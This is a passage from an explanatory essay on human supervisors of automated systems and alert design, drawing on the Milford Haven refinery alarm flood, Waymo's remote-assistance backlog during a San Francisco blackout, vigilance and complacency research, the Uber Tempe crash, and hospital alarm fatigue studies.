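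In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. That allowed less than five seconds of one operator's time for each alarm. If an operator needed 15 seconds to read and understand an alarm, the two together could handle eight a minute, and the backlog would grow by 17 a minute. By the time of the explosion, they would have handled 88 alarms, with 187 remaining. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves no time for operating the plant.

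HSE also found that the control room graphics gave operators no adequate overview of the process, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With a few undisturbed minutes, an operator might have compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out and realised that the valve reading could not be right. But repeated alarms about the consequences of the blockage left nobody time to look for the blockage itself.

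Refineries had acquired so many alarms partly because they had become easy to add. In older control rooms, each alarm needed a lamp, wiring and panel space, so adding one often meant removing another. Digital control systems, which spread from the 1980s, let an engineer add an alarm by typing in a limit. Engineers could justify each alarm as marking a reading that someone ought to know about, but nobody had to justify the total number, at least until industry standards began to set target alarm rates. Some plants now also suppress alarms that are redundant given the plant's current state.

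Alerts can overload a supervisor even when every one of them is true. Raising thresholds to cut false alarms would have helped only a little at Milford Haven, because many of the readings really were abnormal.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases the car also sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. This is an approval request, since the car waits until someone answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced the check out of caution during its early deployment, and it had worked well in smaller outages.

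The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that the first signals failed at about noon and that there were no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5.55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking its cars or returning them to their depots.

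Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and Waymo says the total may include cars stuck in ordinary traffic or behind other vehicles.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. The agencies caution that they keep their records to run emergency services, not to study robotaxis, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the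 power cut.

Their records also show a second queue, on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Most reports of incidents came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, as one would expect from a backlog. According to SFMTA, dispatchers had already made five calls to the hotline during an emergency on 8 June 2025, spending 38 minutes on them without getting an effective response.

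Waymo has attributed the cars' long delays to the spike in requests to its remote agents. That is the company's own account, but it fits both the timing and the long waits on the hotline. Before Waymo gave this explanation, experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the power cut had disabled the mobile phone network, so the cars could not reach the agents at all. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered that explanation and two others. The cars might have been rejecting the agents' advice, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once they exceeded its capacity.

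Smith noted that a poor system for managing requests can cause far longer delays than a staff shortage alone. In pictures from that Saturday, some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who helps cars in the order they asked may spend a minute on one that cannot move until the car in front does. A car waiting in a traffic lane also causes congestion, which creates confusing situations in which more cars may need help. The arrival rate of requests then rises with the length of the queue, which the simple formula does not account for.

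### What went wrong with the confirmation rule

On an ordinary day, a dark traffic signal is unusual, and a car that detects one may have misread the scene, so asking a person to check is worth a short delay. When a third of the city has no electricity, dark signals are expected, so the same check adds much less. It also takes longer, because hundreds of other cars are requesting one. Waymo's static alert, set up for a small fleet and rare outages, triggered a check in both situations. It failed when dark signals became common and the number of requests rose at the same time.

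Waymo addresses these two changes separately. The company can now mark an area as having a blackout, so the cars have the context they lacked and send fewer requests. This is like correcting the drone's vibration threshold for a storm. If the agents' checks ever caught mistakes at dark traffic signals, the cars will now have to avoid more of those mistakes on their own.

Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals, so that the company can act sooner. This is close to what Bainbridge meant by alarms on alarms. The alert responds to the agents' workload, but it goes to the people who run the service and doesn't change the requests the agents receive.

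On 2 March 2026, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the outage. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases. It also reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stop as a separate car. Waymo apologised at the hearing and described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems. Its representatives would not say how long cars had blocked traffic, how many vehicles it had per remote operator, or when it would increase its capacity.

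### Would enough staff solve the problem?

One objection is that Waymo had too few people on duty, and that companies should hire enough supervisors for the worst hour rather than adapt their alerts. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the jams looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software, because Waymo could not cope with so many cars needing help at once.

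Queueing theory supports this reply more strongly than the one-supervisor table suggests, because a shared pool of people does far better than people working separately. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That figure is from 17 February 2026, and the number on duty on the night of the outage may have been different. If requests take a minute on average, any free agent can answer any request, and agents are busy 90 per cent of the time, vehicles wait an average of about two and a half seconds with a pool of 70, compared with nine minutes with one supervisor.

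The same efficiency leaves a pool vulnerable to a surge in demand. At 90 per cent utilisation, the 70 agents handle 63 requests a minute and could handle seven more. If a power cut raises demand by half, the backlog grows by more than 24 requests a minute. After 20 minutes, 490 requests are in the queue and a new one waits seven minutes. When demand returns to normal, the agents need another 70 minutes to catch up. A manager who had seen only ordinary days would have had good reason to think the service was well staffed.

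Staffing for the peak is expensive. If the worst hour brought five times the usual number of requests, the pool would need at least 315 agents, who would be busy about 20 per cent of the time on an ordinary day. Long quiet spells would also raise Bainbridge's problem of keeping people alert. This applies less to Waymo's agents, who only answer requests and could do other work in between. A company could also keep people on call. On 20 December the signals began to fail five hours before the requests surged, which should have been enough time to bring in some on-call agents.

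Hiring more people helps when requests are separate and short. It would have helped much less at Milford Haven, where the 275 alarms all came from one developing accident. Ten more operators with 25 alarms each might have acknowledged every alarm in time and still missed that the valve was shut, because discovering that required someone to combine the readings. The drone supervisor's case falls between these two. She could give two of her four drones to a colleague if the colleague was free and the handover took no longer than the problem.

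Companies can also reduce the demand. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey in a letter published with Interiano's that it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if necessary, calls in more people, moves work to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. This keeps utilisation away from the steep part of the table without changing what any individual alert does.

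A safe fallback also makes requests in the queue less urgent. Interiano says that if no one answers an Aurora truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. In San Francisco, some cars waited in the intersection or the traffic lane, where the wait itself caused harm. According to Smith, a car that simply pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not arguably belongs in a lower class of automation.

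### What outsiders can check

In response to the outage, Missy Cummings, whose work on waiting times sharply cut the fan-out estimates, called for regulation of how robotaxi companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). To judge whether a company has enough staff, a regulator would need to know how often vehicles request help, how long each request takes to handle and how many people are on duty.

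In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their use of remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo said that getting an answer takes seconds on average and that it plans staffing by city and time of day, but it withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. The two figures Waymo has made public imply about 43 vehicles for each agent worldwide. Without the rate of requests, nobody outside the company can work out how close its agents are to the point where queues grow rapidly.

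The inquiry paid more attention to *latency*, the signal's travel time between the vehicle and the remote operator. The companies reported averages from about 80 to 300 milliseconds, and Markey's office treated the differences as a safety concern. They could well be a concern when a person steers a car remotely, but they hardly matter to a car waiting for permission to cross an intersection, compared with the time it spends in the queue. Waymo's median latency from its overseas centres is 250 milliseconds, while a stop had to last at least two minutes, 480 times as long, to count among the 1,593.

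Asking agents to work faster would shorten the queue, but they may make more mistakes if they hurry. Markey's office cites a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The office does not link the agent's mistake to workload, but the case shows that a car can act on a wrong answer, even though every company assured Markey that its vehicles would reject dangerous advice.

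The number of waiting requests is a useful sign of overload, and a system can count them without attaching a sensor to anyone. This count works for a pool of agents who only answer requests. The drone supervisor's workload is harder to measure this way because much of her work never enters a queue. If the wind around drone 3 is rising and she has not noticed, no request is waiting, and the software may record her as free.

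## How attention changes during supervision

The third premise of the argument for adaptive alerts is that a supervisor's attention changes with time and with the system's record. When a drone supervisor overlooks the rising wind around drone 3, she may have been watching for so long that she no longer notices small changes. She may also have stopped checking drone 3 because it never has problems, or she may be so busy saving drone 1 that she doesn't hear the wind warning. Psychologists have studied these lapses separately, and an alert that helps with one can make another worse.

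### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more radar blips as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task. People watched a pointer move in single steps, like a clock hand, and reported when it occasionally made a double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the field, reports that their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour watch.

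People detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. Its size varies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories where about 30 signals appeared per hour. In one, detections fell from about 85 to 75 per cent. In the other two, they fell from around 70 to just above 50 per cent. A 1974 analysis cited in the tank-crew review found that at least half of the loss occurs in the first 15 minutes, so relieving supervisors every hour would be too late to prevent most of it.

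Mackworth found that a telephone call during the watch, or a half-hour break, could reduce or remove the decline. Telling people how well they were doing also worked, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Noyes, in a short history of this research, reports that shorter watches also helped, as did amphetamines in the short term. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, interruptions of only 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

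An alert meant to counter the decrement therefore has to break the monotony, but it doesn't have to report a fault. After 15 quiet minutes, the drone screen could ask the supervisor to confirm where drone 2 is heading. A banner telling her to stay alert would be too similar to the urging that failed. Giving her some of the flying for a while might also restore her attention, but that would be adaptive automation rather than an alert.

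Strain may explain these changes in attention better than boredom does. Grier et al. (2003) describe watching as hard work that leaves people tired, restless and prone to headaches, and argue that the evidence fits a gradual draining of the capacity to concentrate. If so, the interruption should be an easy task, because a difficult puzzle would relieve boredom but not strain.

### Three reasons for a fall in detections

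A watcher may detect fewer signals because she has become worse at telling them from noise, meaning that her sensitivity, *d′*, has fallen. She may instead want stronger evidence before reporting anything, or spend part of the time looking or thinking elsewhere. Detection counts alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but false alarm counts can help. Suppose she first reports 85 per cent of real signals and 5 per cent of harmless events, and her detections later fall to 75 per cent.

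| | Detections | False alarms | *d′* calculated from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 85% | 5% | 2.7 |
| Later, if she is worse at telling signals from noise | 75% | 5% | 2.3 |
| Later, if she wants stronger evidence | 75% | 2.2% | 2.7 |
| Later, if she attends only 88% of the time | 75% | 4.4% | 2.4 |

In the last row, her mind wandered for 12 per cent of the time. Researchers who assumed that she was watching throughout would wrongly conclude that her perception had deteriorated and that she had become more cautious. The 2025 review warns of this mistake. Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the decrement since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to growing caution while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity (*d′*). The review questions how much sensitivity really declines, because many experiments since 1963 have produced so few false alarms.

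The right alert depends on why the supervisor is missing signals. If faint signals have become harder to tell from noise, the screen should make them stronger. When Corcoran and colleagues suddenly made the sounds louder halfway through a watch, people detected more signals for the rest of it. If the supervisor has become cautious because nothing seems to fail, a message that a storm has raised the risk gives her a reason to act on weaker evidence. If she is looking out of the window, neither change will help until something draws her eyes back to the screen.

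The decrement supports using well-timed interruptions more than it supports using a threshold that changes by the minute. It mainly lowers *r*₀, the supervisor's chance of dealing with a failing rotor without an alert, and in the rotor example a much larger fall in *r*₀ hardly reduced the benefit of a fixed threshold.

### Is real work less dull?

The vigilance decrement might be largely a laboratory effect, because supervisors have more varied displays than the clocks used in experiments, colleagues to talk to, and good reasons to care. Some experiments support this. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between six and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal, and found little or no decrement over several hours.

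However, Adams's participants missed signals throughout. Jerison, who asked people to watch three displays at once, found that performance declined from the first signal. The tank-crew review calls the conflict perplexing and suggests that practice may matter, because one experiment found that people maintained their performance on tasks they had practised until they were automatic, but not on tasks that needed deliberate thought.

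Real work can also be harder to monitor than a laboratory display. Failures are usually much rarer than 30 an hour, and people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. They also perform worse when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same. The wartime radar observers who prompted the research were themselves doing real work. The decrement may well differ between a drone centre and a chemical plant, and a company can find out only by measuring it. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence of reduced vigilance after sustained use of AI, and people who review an AI agent's code may likewise catch fewer faults late in a long session.

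### Complacency

Even a wide-awake supervisor can check a reliable system too little, especially when other tasks compete for attention. Researchers call this *complacency*. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency impairs performance. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

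Some participants supervised a routine that detected malfunctions at a constant rate, either high or low. For others, the rate alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people with the alternating one. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people caught them very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

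Some participants with a constant routine had one that was consistently poor, so a routine's consistency seems to matter as well as its quality. The lapse also depended on having other tasks, whereas the vigilance decrement appears even when watching is a person's only task. A telephone call might revive someone who has watched a quiet screen for half an hour, but it would further distract a supervisor who is already neglecting drone 3.

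To counter complacency, an alert should prompt the supervisor to check whatever she has been neglecting, for example by marking drone 3 when she has not looked at it for four minutes. The company could also make the record less steady by occasionally simulating a harmless fault for her to find. The tank-crew review cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals later did better than others, even when signals were rare. But simulated faults take up attention, and she may at first mistake a real fault for a test.

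Complacency does the most harm when a failure triggers no alert. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of failures and the supervisor spots half of the rest. If she stops checking, the share of failures missed rises from 5 to 10 per cent. If the detector catches only 40 per cent of some new kind of fault, the share missed rises from 30 to 60 per cent.

### When looking rarely is sensible

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to loose use of the word "complacency", which implies blame. They argued that a person with several tasks has to divide her attention and should give little of it to a system that seldom fails. Even a supervisor who checks the system on the best possible schedule will sometimes miss a failure. To show complacency, a researcher must work out how often the supervisor should have checked and compare that with how often she did.

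Suppose that checking a drone costs one unit of attention, that every minute a fault goes unnoticed costs four, and that a fault occurs every 200 minutes on average. If she checks every *T* minutes, a fault waits *T*/2 minutes on average before she finds it. Her cost per minute is

1/*T* + (1/200) × 4 × *T*/2 = 1/*T* + *T*/100,

which is lowest when *T* is 10. If the drone becomes 100 times as reliable, the best interval rises to 100 minutes. A fault now goes unnoticed for 50 minutes on average instead of five, but the total cost falls by 90 per cent, from 0.2 to 0.02 units a minute. Anyone who looked only at the 50-minute delay would call her complacent.

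*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this kind of test to data from a flight simulation with one automated task. Unlike in the drone example, the best pattern of looking in its model did not depend on the automation's reliability. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, which may support the claim that they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

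The argument about alerts requires only that the supervisor's attention varies with the system's record, whether or not it should. But the remedy depends on why it varies. If she has forgotten about drone 3, she needs a reminder. If she has good reason to check it rarely, she needs to know when that reason no longer holds, for example because the wind has risen.

The calculation also assumes that a fault can safely go unnoticed until the next check. If a fault can cause a crash within seconds, checking every 10 minutes is little better than checking every 100. The supervisor then has to watch continuously, which people do badly, or depend on an alert.

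### Pilots who missed a loud alarm

An alert only helps if the supervisor notices it. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, Dehais and colleagues (2014) had 28 general aviation pilots make two landings in a simulator, with an alarm sounding during each. The alarm signalled a problem with the landing gear, according to ULaval Nouvelles' *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014). Every pilot noticed it during the calm landing, but 11 of the 28 did not report it or react appropriately when it sounded while they were dealing with windshear, a sudden and dangerous change in the wind.

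*Inattentional deafness* is the failure to notice an audible sound while concentrating on something else. The usual explanation for missed alarms in aviation had been that pilots hear them and choose to ignore them. The simulator experiment alone cannot rule that out, because a pilot struggling with a gust might hear the alarm, ignore it and then forget hearing it.

*Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* offers more direct evidence from recordings of pilots' brain activity during real flights with a high workload. When pilots missed an alarm, their brain response to it was less synchronised between 120 and 230 milliseconds after the sound began. That is very early for a deliberate decision to ignore the alarm, so at least some pilots probably never became aware of it.

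Having heard the alarm before seemed to help. Of the 11 pilots who missed it in the windshear, only three had already flown the calm landing. The other eight had not encountered the alarm before. If half the pilots flew the calm landing first, 21 per cent of that group missed the alarm in windshear, compared with 57 per cent of the others. Dehais and colleagues therefore recommend training pilots on realistic cases.

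Making the alarm louder may not help much, since every pilot could hear it in calm air. In The Conversation's *Why pilots don't always hear alarms*, one of the researchers explains that in danger the brain prioritizes the most relevant sense. For a pilot in a gust, that is likely to be sight, so she may notice a message placed where she is looking more readily than a second sound. She might also notice a vibration. *Busy and confused?* cites evidence that many different alert sounds can impair attention to them, which is a reason not to give every fault on every drone its own tone.

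A supervisor who notices the message still needs time to act on it. The system should therefore also reduce other demands by holding back minor warnings, postponing approval requests or sending some drones to a colleague. If 39 per cent of people fail to react, *r*₁ in the alert rule is at most about 0.6, however good the detector is.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs where the driver was looking and what the car detected.

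A television show was streaming on the driver's phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the stretch of road where the crash happened a lap later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

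| Seconds before impact | Car | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other"; software predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
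| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; emergency begins, but the car neither brakes nor alerts the driver | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Self-driving mode disengages | Steers left |

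The car detected the woman early but did not predict where she was going. Each time the software reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

Uber added the one-second pause before braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to take over. The risk of false alarms is a reason to delay braking, but a much weaker reason to delay a warning sound. In this crash, an immediate sound would have helped very little, because the driver looked up about a fifth of a second later anyway.

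The car's original safety equipment might have made more difference. Uber had set Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency brakes to switch off in self-driving mode, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system working and its sensors performing ideally. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes engaged 1.4 seconds before. Without the driver's help, the brakes avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

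According to the NTSB's figures, hard braking that began two seconds before impact would have stopped the car in time. When the driver looked up, she took about a second to start steering, so to be sure of stopping she needed to look up about three seconds before impact. At that point, the software was still switching between classifying the object as "vehicle" and "other" and had not yet predicted a collision. A sound could probably have got her attention. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control three seconds after an alert that self-driving mode was disengaging.

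An alert based on where she was looking could have sounded without the system recognising the pedestrian. A chime set to sound whenever she looked down for three seconds would have sounded three seconds before impact, which is barely early enough. But it would also have sounded several times in the previous few minutes, and when she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the first lap. Those earlier chimes might have persuaded her to put the phone away.

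The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against complacency as a contributing factor. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. Its supervisors rarely reviewed video from the driver-facing cameras.

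"Complacency" fits the crash better than the vigilance decrement. The driver had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the phone competed for her attention, although she had chosen that distraction. The show was already playing when the car reached the public road, and the 26.5-second look came about 15 minutes later, so her inattention was not simply due to a long watch. Looking rarely was not a sensible strategy either, because she might have only seconds to react. Still, we cannot tell from a single crash whether she would have watched more closely if the car had failed more often. The NTSB relied on earlier research for that link between reliability and monitoring, and its sources on complacency include Moray and Inagaki, who had questioned the idea of complacency.

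Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's infrequent checks caught 18 other safety drivers breaking its phone rules. The company retrained nine and dismissed nine.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and kept Volvo's warning and braking systems switched on. It installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to the driver's supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. The chime was an adaptive alert, but it depended only on gaze, so it would not sound for a driver who was watching the road while thinking about something else. Uber required a break after two hours in the driver's seat, although in most laboratory vigilance tasks attention finishes declining within about 35 minutes.

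## Alert fatigue and the cry-wolf effect

The chime that Uber installed after the Tempe crash would also have sounded for a driver who was watching a cyclist beside the car. The fourth premise of the argument for adaptive alerts is that unnecessary alerts like this change how people respond to later ones. In Aesop's fable, villagers who have run to help a boy for nothing stay home when the wolf really comes. Psychologists call the same response to alarms the *cry-wolf effect*.

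*Alert fatigue* is a broader term for a weaker or slower response to alerts after exposure to many of them. Hospitals, which usually call it alarm fatigue, have worried about it most. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, reported 98 alarm-related injuries between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal, according to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death that the press publicised in 2010. Several low heart rate alarms had sounded before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Their conclusion doesn't establish whether the staff no longer noticed the sound, took it for another false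 alarm, or were too busy to respond, and each explanation would need a different remedy.

### Four mechanisms

*Sensory habituation* is the brain's weakening response to a repeated stimulus. People who move next to a railway soon stop noticing the trains. If habituation explains a missed alert, true alerts should dull the response as much as false ones, and a new sound should restore it. But a little exposure can make an alert easier to notice. In the cockpit experiment by Dehais and colleagues, pilots who had already heard the landing gear alarm once were more likely to notice it in windshear.

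In *learned distrust*, the cry-wolf effect proper, the supervisor notices the alert but doesn't believe it because earlier ones were false. Distrust can spread from one alert to another. In experiments that Ruskin and colleagues review, people who used several diagnostic aids lost trust in all of them when only one was unreliable. The effect was weaker with eight aids than with four. According to the original theory of this effect, it happens even if people know that the aids are unconnected. A drone supervisor who gets many false rotor alerts may start to doubt the battery warnings too. Some people go further and switch the alert off. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, a gas alarm had been inhibited for a year before the 2010 disaster so that false alarms would not wake the crew.

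*Overload* means that the supervisor believes the alert but has no time for it. In a laboratory study by Bliss and Dunn (2000), people responded less well to alarms as their main task became more demanding. Overload is hardly fatigue in the strict sense, because earlier alerts affect her only if she is still dealing with them. Once she has cleared the backlog, she should respond as well as before, whereas distrust could last for months.

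*Probability matching* is the habit of responding to alerts about as often as they are real. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) varied the reliability of alarms in the laboratory and found that most people did this. A supervisor may do it without resenting the alerts, and may know exactly how reliable they are but still follow a poor rule for responding to them.

Suppose that five alerts in every 100 are real, that checking an alert costs $1, and that ignoring a real one costs $100. Checking all 100 alerts costs $100, and ignoring them all costs $500. A supervisor who matches the share of alerts she checks to the share that are real checks five. If she cannot tell which are real, she will miss 95 per cent of the real ones on average. Her average total cost is $5 + $475 = $480, hardly better than ignoring them all.

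Selective checking works much better if the operator can tell the alerts apart. Suppose five of the 100 alerts have a distinctive tone, and four of the five real failures are among them. If she checks only those five, her total loss is 5 for the checks plus 100 for the missed failure, or 105. That is nearly as good as checking everything, with a twentieth of the work. Her response rate is 5 per cent whether or not she can tell the alerts apart, so nobody can tell from a log of response rates alone whether her habit is dangerous or skilled.

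### Compliance and reliance

An alert system also affects what people do while it is silent. The psychologist Joachim Meyer used the term *compliance* for acting when the system issues an alert, and *reliance* for taking no action when it doesn't. For example, a person who complies with a fire alarm leaves the building when it sounds, and a person who relies on it doesn't check for smoke while it is silent.

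False alarms mainly reduce compliance, which lowers the alert rule's *r*₁, the drone supervisor's chance of acting in time when she gets an alert. Misses mainly reduce reliance, so she checks the drones more often herself. This uses up attention but raises *r*₀, her chance of catching a failure without an alert. Her extra checking can partly compensate for a detector that misses failures, but it does not help if she then ignores correct alerts.

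Compliance and reliance are not completely separate. In three studies that Ruskin and colleagues describe, frequent false alarms greatly reduced compliance and somewhat reduced reliance, while frequent misses did the reverse. Ruskin and colleagues also cite Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), among others, for the finding that false alarms damage trust more than misses do. This finding challenges engineers' usual argument for a low alarm threshold, which is that a false alarm wastes only a few seconds.

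Outside the laboratory, false alarms may account for even more of the lost trust, because people see them more often. With the rotor threshold just above 123 and one failure per 1,000 rotors, an alert is right about 9 per cent of the time. The detector misses only five failures among the roughly 98,900 rotors it doesn't flag, or about one in 20,000. Even if it missed half of all failures, only about one in 2,000 unflagged rotors would be a miss. The supervisor would see false alerts every day but might go for months without learning of a miss.

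A low alert threshold can still help with other work, as it did for the student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiment. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with them less but apparently relied more on silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### Two and a half million alarms

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013. The 461 patients' monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

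Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. They did not judge the other two and a half million alarms, although the figure is often quoted as if it applied to intensive care alarms in general. One patient, whose heart signal was weak on most ECG channels, produced 45 per cent of the alarms they examined. The false share ranged from 32 per cent for ventricular fibrillation, which is lethal without treatment, to 97 per cent for an abnormally slow rhythm, so a nurse who treated all six kinds of alarm as equally doubtful would be making a serious mistake.

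Even correct alarms were often useless. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Poor settings caused some of the alarms. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of about 130 to 135, just above the standard alarm limit of 130. The monitor issued 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues note that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and set the rhythm alarm to silent. The study shows how many alarms nurses faced, but it didn't measure how they responded.

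### How nurses respond

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, measured nurses' responses to alarms. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital, using up to six cameras in each patient's room. They called an alarm *actionable* if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By this test, 87 per cent of alarms about patients' condition were non-actionable in intensive care, and 99 per cent were on an ordinary ward.

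An alarm can be correct and still require no action. In intensive care, only 1 per cent of heart rate alarms were actionable, but a better sensor could have removed very few of them because 95 per cent were correct.

The researchers then looked at 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded while no nurse or doctor was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient's equipment in the previous two hours.

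| Non-actionable alarms in the past two hours | Intensive care: median | Intensive care: model estimate | Ward: median | Ward: model estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 2.8 min | 9.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 5.3 min | 11.6 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 8.5 min | 8.3 min | 15.6 min |

On the ward, the median response was fastest after the most alarms, but the estimate rose because some responses became very slow. After 80 or more alarms, nurses took 64 minutes to respond to 90 per cent of them, compared with 25 minutes in the lowest group. The highest group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms.

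The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A difficult second patient, for example, could slow a nurse's response regardless of earlier alarms. Earlier alarms can also give a nurse good reason to respond slowly. If a baby has been kicking a sensor loose all morning, the next alarm probably has the same cause, and a nurse who knows this can reasonably finish what she is doing. The alarm also sent a message to the nurse's phone, but the message gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so it could not help her decide whether to respond immediately.

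A larger study by the same group in one of the hospital's medical units did adjust for other factors. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), 38 nurses cared for 100 children whose monitors produced 11,745 alarms, 50 of them actionable. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Other things did:

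| Comparison | Response time |
|---|---|
| Lethal heart rhythm alarm / other alarms | 1.2 / 10.4 min |
| Nurse has one patient / more than two | 3.5 / 10.6 min |
| Patient had an earlier alarm that needed action / had not | 5.5 / 10.7 min |
| Family absent / present | 6.3 / 11.7 min |
| Nurse has under a year's experience / more | 4.4 / 8.8 min |

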